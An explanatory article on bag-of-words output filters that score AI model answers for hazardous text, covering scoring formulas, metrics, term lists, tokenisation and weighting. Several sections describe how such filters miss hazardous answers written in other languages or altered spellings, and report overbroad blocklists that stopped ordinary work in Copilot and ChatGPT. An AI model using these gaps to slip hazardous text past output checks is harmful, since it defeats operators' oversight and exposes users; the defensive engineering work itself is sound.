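# Bag-of-words filters for hazardous text in AI model outputs

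## What a bag-of-words output filter does

A bag-of-words output filter is a program that counts the words in an AI model's answer, ignoring their order, and flags the answer when the counts add up to a high enough score. An output filter is any check that reads a model's answer and blocks, withholds or reports it before or while the user reads it. Companies that run AI models use these filters against hazardous text, which is text that could lead to harm, such as working instructions for a weapon or encouragement to self-harm. Many output filters are now neural networks. Word counting is much older and simpler, and it is still used both as a standalone product feature and as a part of larger systems that takes little compute.

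### Between the model and the user

Many services check the user's prompt as well as the model's answer. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure OpenAI, the company's cloud service for running OpenAI's models, passes both through a set of classifiers, most of them neural. If the classifiers flag an answer that was meant to be sent all at once, the application normally receives no text, only a code giving the reason. If the filtering system is down or too slow, the answer goes out unfiltered, with an error message that the application has to check for.

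Chat products usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the operator must either delay the text until a filter has scanned it or risk showing users hazardous text. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both options for Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. In synchronous mode, the default, the filter scans each chunk of the answer before the user sees it. In asynchronous mode, the user sees each chunk immediately while the filter scans in the background, and the filter cuts off the rest of the answer if it detects a problem. Asynchronous mode suits a word-counting filter badly because the score builds up as the answer gets longer. An answer containing many mildly suspicious words may reach the flagging score only near its end, after the user has read most of it.

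Once the filter has flagged an answer, it can block the answer and show a stock message, withhold it until a person or a slower, more accurate classifier has checked it, or let it through and log the detection. Human review is workable for an overnight batch of documents but much less so for a live conversation. Logging is useful before launch. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends a "detect mode", in which the filter reports what it would have caught but takes no action, so that the operator can study its mistakes without customers noticing. Logs also show patterns across many answers. Elastic, which makes log-search software, has an alert rule called *Unusual High Word Policy Blocks Detected* that counts the word-filter blocks for each Bedrock user and flags anyone with more than five.

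The right threshold for flagging text depends on what the filter then does with it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) counted one wrongly blocked legitimate e-mail as being as bad as 999 junk e-mails let through if the filter deletes suspected junk. They thought 9 was more reasonable if the filter instead returns the message and asks the sender to post it again to a private address.

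### From an answer to a row of counts

A bag of words is a text represented only by how often each term occurs in it. "Bag" is a mathematical term for a collection that keeps repeats and has no order. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, illustrate it by reducing a short film review to word counts, such as six for "it", five for "I" and one for "love". Because the representation discards word order, "Mary is quicker than John" and "John is quicker than Mary" become the same bag, as an example in the Stanford NLP Group's online textbook shows.

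A term is whatever the filter counts. Usually that is a single word, or unigram, but it can also be a run of n adjacent words, called an n-gram, or a string of characters. Put the bags for several texts under one another, with a column for every term that occurs in any of them, and the result is a document-term matrix. Take three harmless answers:

- A: "turn off the power then open the panel"
- B: "open the window then open the door"
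- C: "the power is off"

With single words as terms, their matrix has three rows and ten columns.

| | turn | off | the | power | then | open | panel | window | door | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A real matrix has thousands of columns and is mostly zeros, so programs store only the nonzero cells. The filter's builder fixes the columns in advance, using either example texts or a list written by hand. The filter turns each new answer into another row. A word without a column adds nothing to that row, even if it would alarm a human reader.

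### The score

To get from a row of counts to a decision, the filter multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = b + Σₜ wₜ · nₜ(x)

Here x is the answer, nₜ(x) is the number of times term t occurs in it, wₜ is the weight of that term, and b is a constant starting value. The filter flags the answer when s(x) reaches a threshold that the operator picks. Terms with positive weights raise s(x), terms with negative weights lower it, and terms with zero weight have no effect.

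Suppose an operator wants to flag answers about electrical repairs. The weights are 2 for "power", 1.5 for "panel", 0.5 for "open", −1 for "window" and 0 for every other word, with b = −1 and a threshold of 2. Answer A contains "power", "panel" and "open" once each, so it scores −1 + 2 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 3 and is flagged. Answer B contains "open" twice and "window" once, so it scores −1 + 1 − 1 = −1 and passes. Answer C contains "power" once and no other word with a nonzero weight, so it scores −1 + 2 = 1 and also passes. These weights are made up for the example. In practice, a formula or learning algorithm usually derives them from labelled examples. Jurafsky and Martin note that two of the standard algorithms, naive Bayes and logistic regression, both produce a linear score of this form.

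"Linear" means that each occurrence of a term adds the same amount to the score, whatever words surround it. "Power" adds 2 whether the sentence is about fuse boxes or the power of prayer. Only the amounts added by other terms can offset such confusions.

A keyword blocklist, probably the most familiar kind of text filter, is a special case of the same formula. Every listed term has a weight of 1, every other term has a weight of 0, b is zero, and the threshold is 1, so the filter flags any answer that contains a listed term. A threshold of 2 requires two hits, and the builder has to decide whether one listed word used twice should be enough. If not, the filter counts each term as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, however often it appears.

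AWS and Microsoft both sell blocklists of this sort as output filters. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes one for Bedrock that takes up to 10,000 entries of up to three words each and checks for exact matches in prompts, answers or both. A single match triggers the block. Microsoft lets customers filter outputs with their own list or a ready-made list of English profanity, and an entry in their own list can also be a pattern that matches several spellings. The formula needs no change to handle phrases, since a three-word entry is an n-gram with a weight of 1.

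A blocklist lacks two abilities that the general score has. It cannot add up weak evidence, because each word either triggers the filter by itself or has no effect. It also has no negative weights, so words that suggest a text is harmless cannot offset a listed word, whereas "window" lowered answer B's score in the example above.

### Counting the mistakes

To judge a filter, someone has to label a set of answers as hazardous or harmless and then compare the filter's decisions with those labels. For example, human labellers might call 20 of 1,000 answers hazardous.

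| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 (hits) | 49 (false alarms) | 64 |
| Not flagged | 5 (misses) | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of hazardous answers that the filter flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hazardous, here 15 of 64, or about 23%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that the filter flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all answers that are hazardous, 2% in this set.

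Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse, but the table shows that a filter can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision. The filter flags only 5% of harmless answers, yet more than three of every four flags are false because harmless answers outnumber hazardous ones by 49 to 1.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is nearly useless when the target is rare. The filter in the table is 94.6% accurate, while a filter that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a pie company searching a million tweets for the 100 that mention its pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of the 100.

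F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R). In the table it is 0.36. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers than the ordinary average (here 0.49), so a filter cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. When a filter sorts text into several categories, macro F1 is the average of the categories' F1 scores, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The alternative is to pool all the decisions first, which lets the most common category dominate. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a program sorts e-mail into urgent, normal and spam with precisions of 0.42, 0.52 and 0.86. Averaging these gives 0.60, while pooling the decisions gives 0.73, because most of the mail is spam, the category the program handles best.

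All of these figures except the base rate depend on the operator's threshold, but AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hazardous answer scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two hazardous answers score 3 and 1, and three harmless ones score 2, 0 and −1, the hazardous answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every hazardous answer outscores every harmless one. AUROC measures how well a filter ranks answers, but not how many false alarms an operator will face on a given day, which depends on the threshold and the volume of harmless traffic.

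### Libraries, then junk mail

The phrase "bag of words" goes back at least to the linguist Zellig Harris, who wrote in his 1954 article *Distributional Structure* that "language is not merely a bag of words but a tool". Librarians and engineers found that a document's words, without their order, were often enough to sort it by subject. Jurafsky and Martin trace the naive Bayes classifier to M. E. Maron's 1961 work on assigning documents to subject categories. In 1962, Harold Borko of the System Development Corporation published one of the first document-term matrices. In *A Vector Space Model for Automatic Indexing* (1975), Salton, Wong and Yang treated each document as a list of term weights, or a point in a space with one dimension per term. Documents on similar subjects lie close together in this space. They judged their methods by recall, the share of relevant documents that a search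 retrieved, and precision, the share of retrieved documents that were relevant.

A method for finding documents was adapted to block junk e-mail. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), Sahami, Dumais and colleagues trained a naive Bayes filter on messages that people had already sorted. They argued that the hand-written rules then in use needed constant retuning and gave only a yes or no, with no degree of confidence. Their filter checked which of 500 selected terms a message contained and labelled it junk only if the estimated probability that it was junk exceeded 99.9%. Using words alone, it reached 97.1% precision and 94.3% recall on 251 later messages.

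Those figures overstate how well the method would work on AI outputs. Most of the mail in the collection was junk, and the filter misjudged 6.6% of the legitimate test messages. At a base rate of 2%, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of only about 23%. Performance also fell on a more realistic mix of e-mail. A fuller version of the filter, which also used phrases and facts such as the sender's type of address, had 100% precision and 98.3% recall on the original collection. On a year of one user's mail, about a fifth of it junk, precision was 92.3% and recall was 80.0%.

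Androutsopoulos and colleagues then compared a learned filter with a hand-made one on 1,099 personal messages, 481 of them junk. The hand-made filter used the 58 keyword patterns supplied with Microsoft Outlook 2000. It had a precision of 95% and a recall of 53%, so it caught 255 junk messages and wrongly flagged 13 legitimate ones. In their original, case-sensitive form, the patterns caught only 39% of the junk. The researchers judged the learned word filter "by far superior". A Stanford lecture from January 2025 still describes hand-coded word rules as "high-precision, low-recall" and expensive to maintain.

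Junk mail was easy to filter by its words, though. Androutsopoulos and colleagues remarked that a message is spam because it is mass-mailed, not because of its content, and that word filters worked only because the junk mail of the time used distinctive language, on topics that rarely came up in legitimate mail. A hazardous answer from an AI model does not necessarily use distinctive language. A warning about mixing cleaning products and an instruction to mix them can share nearly all their vocabulary.

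### Why people still use it

Part of the reason is that the filter is fast and needs little computing power. To score an answer, it looks up each word in a table and does one small sum, which an ordinary processor can do as fast as any model can write. Heavier checks take longer, and Microsoft tells customers that its guardrails, which include neural classifiers, add roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they examine the text. A word filter can therefore check every answer and send only the suspicious ones on to a slower check.

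The other reason is that anyone can trace a decision to its cause. When Bedrock's word filter finds a match, its report gives the matching word and the action taken, in the format specified in AWS's *GuardrailCustomWord*. With weighted terms, the explanation is a short sum. Answer A scored 3 because "power" contributed 2, "panel" 1.5 and "open" 0.5, less the starting value of 1. Without "panel" it would have scored 1.5 and passed. A guard model, a neural network trained to judge whether a prompt or an answer is unsafe, provides no such breakdown because its output depends on millions or billions of parameters acting together. An operator who decides that "panel" is causing false alarms can lower its weight and calculate in advance exactly how much the score of every other answer containing the word will change.

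## Choosing the terms and splitting answers into words

A filter can count only the terms that have a column in its matrix, so its builder has to decide which terms to include and how to split answers into pieces that can be matched against them. The terms can come from people who know the subject, a language model, or a set of labelled answers, and builders often combine these sources.

### Lists written by people

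An expert can write a list of terms without labelled examples, and can include rare terms that a sample of answers would probably lack. The list will miss terms the expert did not think of, as well as slang and product names that come into use later, so someone has to keep adding to it.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard for public generative AI services in force since November 2025, shows how much work a keyword filter can involve. An appendix describes a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, which the provider updates at least once a week. The library should hold at least 200 keywords for each of eight broad risks, such as the promotion of violence, and at least 100 for each of nine forms of discrimination. The appendix is for reference only, but the main text requires services that run on a user's own device to review generated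 content with keyword libraries or similar technology. These services must update the libraries regularly while the device is online, so a phone that stays offline keeps using an old list.

Operators can also use an existing list. Thorn's *Introducing the CSAM Keyword Hub* (2024) describes a free collection of more than 37,000 words and phrases related to child sexual abuse, in several languages, that can be used to check AI prompts and responses, among other uses. Online platforms contributed the entries, and Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, sorted them into five tiers by how likely a match is to reveal a real violation. Thorn warns that even an exact match needs investigation for context.

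Hand-written lists easily become too broad. In 2021, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University and colleagues studied the list of 1,170 words that GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, applied to its input and output. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list included "Israel", "liberal" and "socialist" as well as offensive terms, and Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were there more to prevent embarrassment than to protect anyone. Users in the forum thread *Copilot stops working on gender* reported that the assistant also stopped on code containing "gender" or "sex". One worked in fashion, where customers' age and gender are basic data.

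People's names are risky entries because different people can share the same name. In November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". OpenAI said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The company fixed that entry, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that several other names still produced an error.

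Labelled examples help even when people write the list, because the builder can use them to test it. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers wrote a blocklist to remove stories and essays about hostile AI from training documents. They wanted it to catch all 230 such texts in a labelled set of 529 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The list also caught documents about science, software and ecology, and its most frequent triggers included "machine learning" and "neural networks". These false alarms may be acceptable when filtering training data, where losing one document hardly matters, but in a live service each one deprives a user of an answer.

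Checking each entry separately is more useful still, since a few bad entries can cause most of the false alarms. *MuTox* (2024) ran public lists of toxic words over speech data and calculated the precision of every term that turned up. Precision was above 0.4 for 59 of 110 English terms and 110 of 187 Spanish terms. Variants of "stupid" and "fool" matched often but were seldom toxic in context, while some strong swear words had a precision above 0.8.

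### Lists extracted by a language model

A language model can screen far more candidate terms than an expert could. *ExpGuard* (2026), a project on content moderation in finance, healthcare and law, started with about 766,000 terms that a program had collected automatically. It used the public database Wikidata to remove non-technical entries, then OpenAI's GPT-4o to select terms that could appear in harmful instructions. A term stayed on the list only if at least two human annotators approved it, which left 2,646 terms.

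The team told GPT-4o to keep only universally used terms and to leave out anything specific to a country, region or person. That keeps the list tidy, but it would omit a medicine's local brand name. A model's list also lacks any term missing from the source material, so a builder who wants current vocabulary has to collect new material, run the extraction again and pay for another round of human review.

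The builder also has to count how often each term appears in harmless text. A model given the word "pressure" in a list, without context, can judge whether it has dangerous uses, but not how many cooking answers it would flag. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a language model to extract a 6,178-term biology blocklist for filtering training documents, and compared how often each term occurred in worrying papers and in general biology papers.

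### Terms learned from labelled answers

With enough labelled answers, a builder can do without a list. The program takes every term in the collection as a candidate and keeps those that are much more common in one class than in the other. One way to rank the candidates is the odds ratio, which Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, used in a safety system for educational chatbots:

S(w) = [(U₁ + α) / (U₀ + α)] ÷ [(H₁ + α) / (H₀ + α)]

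Here U₁ and U₀ are the numbers of unsafe texts with and without the term w, and H₁ and H₀ are the corresponding numbers for harmless texts. The constant α, usually 1, prevents division by zero. A score of 1 means the term is equally common in both classes.

Suppose the builder of the electrical-repair filter has 100 answers about repairs and 100 about other things. "Fuse" occurs in 19 of the repair answers and 1 of the others, so its score is (20/82) ÷ (2/100), or about 12. "Open" occurs in 39 answers in each group, so it scores 1. "Solenoid" occurs in one repair answer and none of the others. With α it scores about 2, but without α its score would be infinite and it would rank first because of a single answer.

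Fei and colleagues applied the formula to about 20,000 keywords, which they had gathered with the help of a language model and manual review. They tried keeping the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and 5% gave the best F1. Some high-scoring terms, such as "hate speech" and "commit crimes", also appear in students' ordinary questions, like how free speech differs from hate speech. Experts then removed noisy terms and added missing ones, partly in response to mistakes in live use, which left 350 keywords that block a prompt outright. Fei and colleagues used this keyword filter only on students' prompts and checked the chatbot's answers with a neural classifier.

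A vocabulary learned from labelled answers omits any hazardous word that never appeared in them, even one that would be obvious to an expert. It can also include misleading terms. If most of the hazardous examples came from one AI model, phrases that model uses often will look like signs of danger, and if the collection has few refusals, so will the words that a refusal repeats from the user's request. Keeping the vocabulary current requires labelling new answers whenever the AI model or its users' interests change. A sensible compromise is to learn most of the vocabulary and let experts add rare terms and remove irrelevant ones.

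### Where a word begins and ends

Tokenisation splits a text into the units that the filter counts. It usually starts by converting everything to lower case, so that "Power" at the start of a sentence counts as "power". The Outlook junk-mail patterns, for example, caught far more junk once they ignored case. However, lower-casing also merges "Polish" with "polish" and "US" with "us".

The program also needs to know where words begin and end. Suppose an operator wants to flag answers about cats and searches for the letters "cat" anywhere in the text. The filter would wrongly flag the sentence "Scatter the seeds in a sunny location" because "scatter" and "location" both contain those letters. It would also flag "education", "delicate" and "catalogue".

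To avoid matching terms inside longer words, a filter can count a term only when it stands alone. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a machine-translation project, compiled lists of toxic words for 200 languages. It counts a listed item only if there is a space, or the start or end of the line, on each side, so a short swear word inside "bass" does not count. On its own, that rule would miss the listed term "cat" before a comma, so the program has to strip or separate punctuation first. The rule would also miss "cats", which needs either its own entry or stemming.

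Stemming reduces words to a shared stem, so that "repair", "repairs" and "repairing" use one column. Without it, list writers have to list every form themselves. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022), one of the few studies here that applied word lists to model outputs, examined misses caused by lists that lacked a derived form or a spelling variant. But stemmers also merge loosely related words. For example, the widely used Porter stemmer reduces both "university" and "universe" to "univers".

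Technical names cause the most trouble, because their punctuation and digits carry meaning. By default, scikit-learn's *CountVectorizer*, a standard word-counting tool, keeps only runs of two or more letters or digits and treats all punctuation as a gap. That has odd effects:

| Text | Terms counted |
|---|---|
| vitamin C | vitamin |
| omega-3 | omega |
| 1-propanol | propanol |
| 2-propanol | propanol |
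| CD10+ B cells | cd10, cells |
| interleukin 1β | interleukin, 1β |
| interleukin 1 beta | interleukin, beta |

Splitting turns two different alcohols into the same term and two spellings of one protein into different terms. The last few rows are realistic, since the blocklist from *Deep Ignorance* contains both "cd10+ b cells" and "interleukin 1β". List entries and answers have to go through the same tokeniser. If a builder adds "omega-3" as a single-word column but keeps the default splitting, the column will always be zero because the program never produces that term.

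The builder can write a different rule that keeps hyphens, plus signs and single characters. Then "step-by-step" becomes one term and no longer matches "step by step", so the new rule needs testing too. The default rule also treats quantities inconsistently, dropping the 5 from "bake for 5 minutes" but keeping the 50 in "bake for 50 minutes". Replacing every number with a placeholder is more consistent, but the filter can then no longer distinguish a safe amount from a dangerous one.

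### Stop words

Many programs shrink the matrix by deleting stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". Many English stop-word lists include "not". Deleting "do", "not" and "the" turns both "open the panel" and "do not open the panel" into "open panel", so the filter gives them the same score whatever weights it uses. Keeping "not" helps only partly, because a bag of single words does not record what "not" applied to, but it does allow the program to include phrases containing "not" as terms.

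*Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages* (Nothman, Qin and Yurchak, 2018) compared 52 English stop word lists and found that some contained "hasn't" but not "hadn't", and that "computer" had also been included. Some lists also don't match the tokeniser's output. The default rule above turns "hasn't" into "hasn", which a list containing only "hasn't" will not remove. The scikit-learn documentation describes known issues with its built-in English list, and the library can instead drop terms that occur in more than a chosen share of the texts. For a hazard filter, it is probably safest to remove no stop words at first, because a learned filter can give "the" a weight close to zero.

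### A list works in one language

A keyword filter built at Foundation AI, part of the network-equipment company Cisco, shows how text in the wrong language affects this kind of filter. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*. They used it to measure how much of the public data for training chat models concerns cybersecurity. It was not a safety filter, and they ran it only on the prompts in those datasets, not on the answers.

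The filter had 795 English keywords, from general ideas such as "encryption" to the names of tools and attacks. It also had patterns for structured identifiers, such as the catalogue numbers of known software flaws, so that one pattern could replace thousands of entries. Matching ignored case. A neural classifier then sorted the matching prompts by topic.

In early runs, 17 of the keywords proved too general. They included "sandbox", "policy" and "secure", and abbreviations such as "APT" and "DOS", which in lowercase are the English word "apt" and the Spanish word "dos" ("two"). The team stopped counting these 17 towards the threshold. Even so, the remaining keywords matched 37,451 prompts in OpenOrca, the largest dataset, while the final estimate, which also used the neural classifier, was 8,555. In the much smaller Alpaca dataset the two figures were 172 and 168, so the same list can be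 much more precise on one dataset than on another. In a third dataset, the keywords matched a request for a free-verse poem about the guardians of a digital fortress.

The other fault was that the filter missed cybersecurity prompts in every language but English. Weerawardhena and colleagues therefore used FastText, a program that detects a text's language, to exclude non-English prompts from the analysis. This made their percentages more accurate, but the filter still covered only English.

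Someone measuring a dataset can exclude foreign text, but a live service must handle every answer. Suppose the electrical-repair filter from the previous section receives answer A in French: "Coupez le courant, puis ouvrez le panneau." The English version scored 3 and triggered a flag. The filter has no columns for the French words, so the French version gets only the starting value, −1, as a French bread recipe would. The low score is therefore no evidence that the answer is harmless. An operator who detects the language first can send the answer to a list in that language or to a multilingual classifier, or withhold it if neither exists.

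Public lists exist for many languages, but they contain swear words, slurs and abuse, so they are of little use against dangerous instructions. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), a study of searching training data, used one that covers 28 languages, including Kabyle and Thai, and another that covers more than 137. For chemical weapons, the researchers had to compile their own list from a single book.

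Translating an English list is a start, but the translator must also supply the inflected forms. Polish nouns, for example, have seven cases in both singular and plural. The rule that a term must stand alone cannot work in languages written without spaces, such as Chinese and Thai, so the program must either use a separate tool to find the words or match strings of characters instead. Testing is also harder. *No Language Left Behind* had no labelled toxic text for its 200 languages, so it used a machine-translated English test set, and it acknowledges that translation can change how toxic a sentence is. The Chinese standard calls for test questions in every language a service supports, but its keyword guidance has no such condition.

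### Different spellings of the same word

Sometimes an answer contains a listed term but spells it differently. Spelling normalisation converts variants to one form before the program counts words. It can map "colour" to "color", or a curly apostrophe to a straight one. Computers can also store "é" either as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent mark. The two look identical on screen but do not match until the program converts one to the other.

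Each rule can also merge words that should stay separate. Changing every "ae" to "e" merges "encyclopaedia" with "encyclopedia" but also turns "Michael" into "Michel". Builders therefore exempt some kinds of text, such as web addresses, and avoid rules that destroy too much information.

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, measured how much normalisation helps. They had trained a neural classifier to sort Polish text into five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They took 520 hazardous user prompts, altered the spelling in six ways and ran the classifier on each version, with and without normalisation. The table gives averages over the six alterations.

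| Version of the prompts | Mean macro F1 | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.496 | – |
| Altered | 0.405 | 8.7% |
| Altered, then normalised | 0.473 | 3.0% |

"Changed predictions" are yes-or-no decisions about a category that differ from the classifier's decision on the original prompt. Normalising recovered about three quarters of the lost F1 and removed about two thirds of the changed predictions, without any retraining. The recovery was incomplete partly because the team chose not to normalise one kind of alteration.

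These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Górski and colleagues call the experiment a "partly closed loop" because their normaliser reversed their own alterations, and they do not claim that it would work against someone who adapts to it. Since every prompt in the set was hazardous, the experiment could not test whether normalising causes false alarms on harmless text. Macro F1 is also unreliable here because it gives the crime and vulgarity categories equal weight, although nearly all the prompts concern crime and only a handful are vulgar.

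The effect on a word-counting filter could well be larger. A neural classifier can still use the rest of the sentence when it doesn't recognise a word, but an unrecognised spelling adds nothing to a word count. The team trained a word-count baseline but reported no results for it on the altered prompts.

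## Giving each term a weight

With the columns in place, the builder has to settle how much each term adds to the score. This involves two choices: what number the filter takes from the term's count in an answer, and what weight multiplies that number. In symbols,

s(x) = b + Σₜ wₜ · f(nₜ(x))

where f turns the raw count into the number that the filter uses.

### What a repeated word is worth

The simplest f is 1 if the term appears and 0 if it doesn't, which assumes that repeats carry no information. The raw count, f(n) = n, assumes that the tenth occurrence adds as much evidence as the first.

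Which assumption is more accurate depends on the term. McCallum and Nigam, in *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Text Classification*, give the example of numbers in news agency stories. Every story has a date, so the presence of a number doesn't help classify it, but stories about company earnings contain many more numbers than the rest. They tested both versions on five collections of web pages, newsgroup posts and news stories, and using counts led to 27% fewer errors on average than using presence. Presence worked best with small vocabularies. On pages from university computer science departments, it reached 87% accuracy with 100 words, while counts reached 86% with 5,000.

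Jurafsky and Martin, however, report that clipping every count to 1 often helps to separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because McCallum and Nigam's presence model also used each vocabulary word missing from a text as evidence, while clipping only ignores repeats. None of these texts came from an AI model, so a builder would need to test both full and clipped counts on labelled answers.

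A damped count is a compromise, usually f(n) = log₂(1 + n), which gives 1 for one occurrence, 2 for three and 3 for seven. There is good evidence for its assumption that each repeat adds less than the one before. In *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers*, Rennie, Shih and colleagues compared real documents with the statistical model behind raw counts, which treats every word of a text as an independent draw. Under that model, the chance of an average word appearing nine times in one document is less than 1 in 10²¹. In the real documents, it was about 1 in 22,000. Words tend to repeat within a text because one that mentions fuses once is probably about fuses, so the first mention carries most of the evidence.

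The logarithm grows slowly but without limit. In *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, Robertson describes a curve with a ceiling, f(n) = (k + 1)n / (k + n), where n is the number of times the term occurs. The curve is part of BM25, a widely used formula for ranking search results. It equals 1 for a single occurrence and never exceeds k + 1. The last row of the table uses k = 1.2.

| Occurrences | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
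|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raw count | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Damped, log₂(1 + n) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| BM25 curve | 1 | 1.57 | 1.88 | 2.04 |

The choice of how to count repeated terms matters most for ambiguous words. The electrical-repair filter gives "power" a weight of 2, with b = −1 and a threshold of 2. An essay on political power that uses the word 15 times and contains no other weighted term scores 29 with raw counts, 7 with the logarithm, about 3 with the BM25 curve and 1 with presence, so only the presence version lets it through.

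### Tf-idf measures rarity

The most widely known way to set the weights themselves comes from document search. Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*, argued that a term's usefulness in a search depends on how many documents contain it, whatever it means. "Index" has a fairly precise meaning, but in a collection of documents about information science its stem occurred in 199 of 797, so it did little to narrow a search. Her formula gave whole-number weights. In a collection of 200 documents, a term found in 90 of them had a weight of 2 and a term found in three had a weight of 7. The modern version, called inverse document frequency or idf, is smoother:

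idf(t) = ln(N / dₜ)

Here N is the number of texts in the collection and dₜ is the number that contain the term. Multiplying idf by the term's count in a text gives tf-idf.

Spärck Jones's weights improved search results on all three of her test collections. She also tried deleting the most common terms, but this lowered the best recall a search could reach, in one collection from 75% to 25%. About half the terms in a typical request were very common, so the searches needed them.

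The formula does not measure hazard, though. In a collection of 10,000 answers, any term found in 100 of them gets a weight of ln(100) = 4.61, whether it names a poison, a plumbing part or a type of poem. This does no harm in a search, because the user has already chosen the relevant terms and idf only ranks them against one another. An output filter has no query, so if it weighted its whole vocabulary by idf, it would give high scores to any answer full of unusual words, including one about Byzantine coins.

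Idf makes more sense on a list of terms that people have already judged hazardous, where it reduces the weight of broad entries such as "policy" and "secure", which caused many false matches for Cisco's keyword filter. The collection used to compute idf should consist of ordinary answers, because hazardous terms are common in a collection made up mostly of hazardous text and would get low weights.

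Builders also feed tf-idf values into an algorithm that learns from labelled examples which rare terms are hazardous. The benefit seems modest. Rennie and colleagues tested three adjustments to the counts on web pages, newsgroup posts and news stories, and found idf less useful than damping or adjusting for length.

### The log-odds weight of naive Bayes

Naive Bayes uses labels directly. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is hazardous are the odds before reading it, multiplied by how much more likely its words are in a hazardous answer than in a harmless one. The "naive" assumption is that, within each class, terms occur independently of one another, so the program can calculate a ratio for each term separately and multiply them all together. Taking logarithms turns the product into the filter's usual sum, with

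wₜ = ln(pₜ / qₜ) and b = ln(H / G)

Here pₜ is the share of hazardous answers that contain the term, qₜ is the share of harmless answers that contain it, and H and G are the numbers of hazardous and harmless answers in the labelled set. A term equally common in both classes gets a weight of zero, and one more common in harmless answers gets a negative weight.

This version ignores terms that are absent from an answer. Taking absences into account changes b, and changes the weight to

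wₜ = ln[pₜ(1 − qₜ) / (qₜ(1 − pₜ))]

This is the logarithm of the odds ratio that Fei and colleagues used to rank keywords, so "fuse", with a ratio of about 12, would get a weight of 2.5. In a filter that uses raw counts, pₜ and qₜ are instead the term's share of all the words in each class.

Robertson derives idf from the log-odds weight for the case where no documents have been labelled. If every term is equally likely to occur in a relevant document and almost the whole collection is irrelevant, the weight is approximately a constant plus ln(N / dₜ). Using idf to measure hazard therefore assumes, in effect, that a hazardous answer is as likely to contain "sonnet" as the name of a poison.

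Like the odds ratio, these weights need a constant to keep them finite when a term never occurs in one of the classes. Adding it is called smoothing, and amounts to counting imaginary sightings. In add-one smoothing, as McCallum and Nigam apply it to presence,

pₜ = (hₜ + 1) / (H + 2) and qₜ = (gₜ + 1) / (G + 2)

where hₜ and gₜ are the numbers of hazardous and harmless answers that contain the term.

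Suppose a labelled set has 100 hazardous and 10,000 harmless answers, and a term occurs in 40 of the hazardous answers and 50 of the harmless ones. The ratio is (41/102) ÷ (51/10,002), or about 79, so the term's weight is ln(79) = 4.37. Since b = ln(100/10,000) = −4.61, an answer with this term and no other evidence scores −0.24, which corresponds to a 44% probability of being hazardous. This matches the labelled set, where 40 of the 90 answers containing the term (44%) were hazardous.

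### Why one sighting outranks forty

A term that occurs in one hazardous answer and no harmless ones has a ratio of (2/102) ÷ (1/10,002), or about 196, and a weight of 5.28. The filter would treat it as stronger evidence than the term that occurs in 40 hazardous answers, although it might be a typo or a surname. The version of the formula that includes absences gives the same ranking, with weights of 5.30 and 4.88.

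Most of that 5.28 comes from the smoothing. A term that occurs in neither set would get ln[(1/102) ÷ (1/10,002)] = 4.59, because the one imaginary occurrence added to each set is a much larger share of 100 answers than of 10,000. The single real occurrence adds only the remaining 0.69. The common term's 50 real occurrences in harmless answers lower its weight.

Strengthening the smoothing by adding more imaginary sightings to both classes does not help here. The table shows the weights when the builder replaces the 1 in each formula with a larger number α and the 2 with 2α.

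| Hazardous / harmless answers with the term | α = 1 in both classes | α = 10 in both classes | α = 1 hazardous, 100 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 50 | 4.37 | 4.24 | 3.31 |
| 1 / 0 | 5.28 | 4.52 | 0.69 |
| 0 / 0 | 4.59 | 4.42 | 0 |

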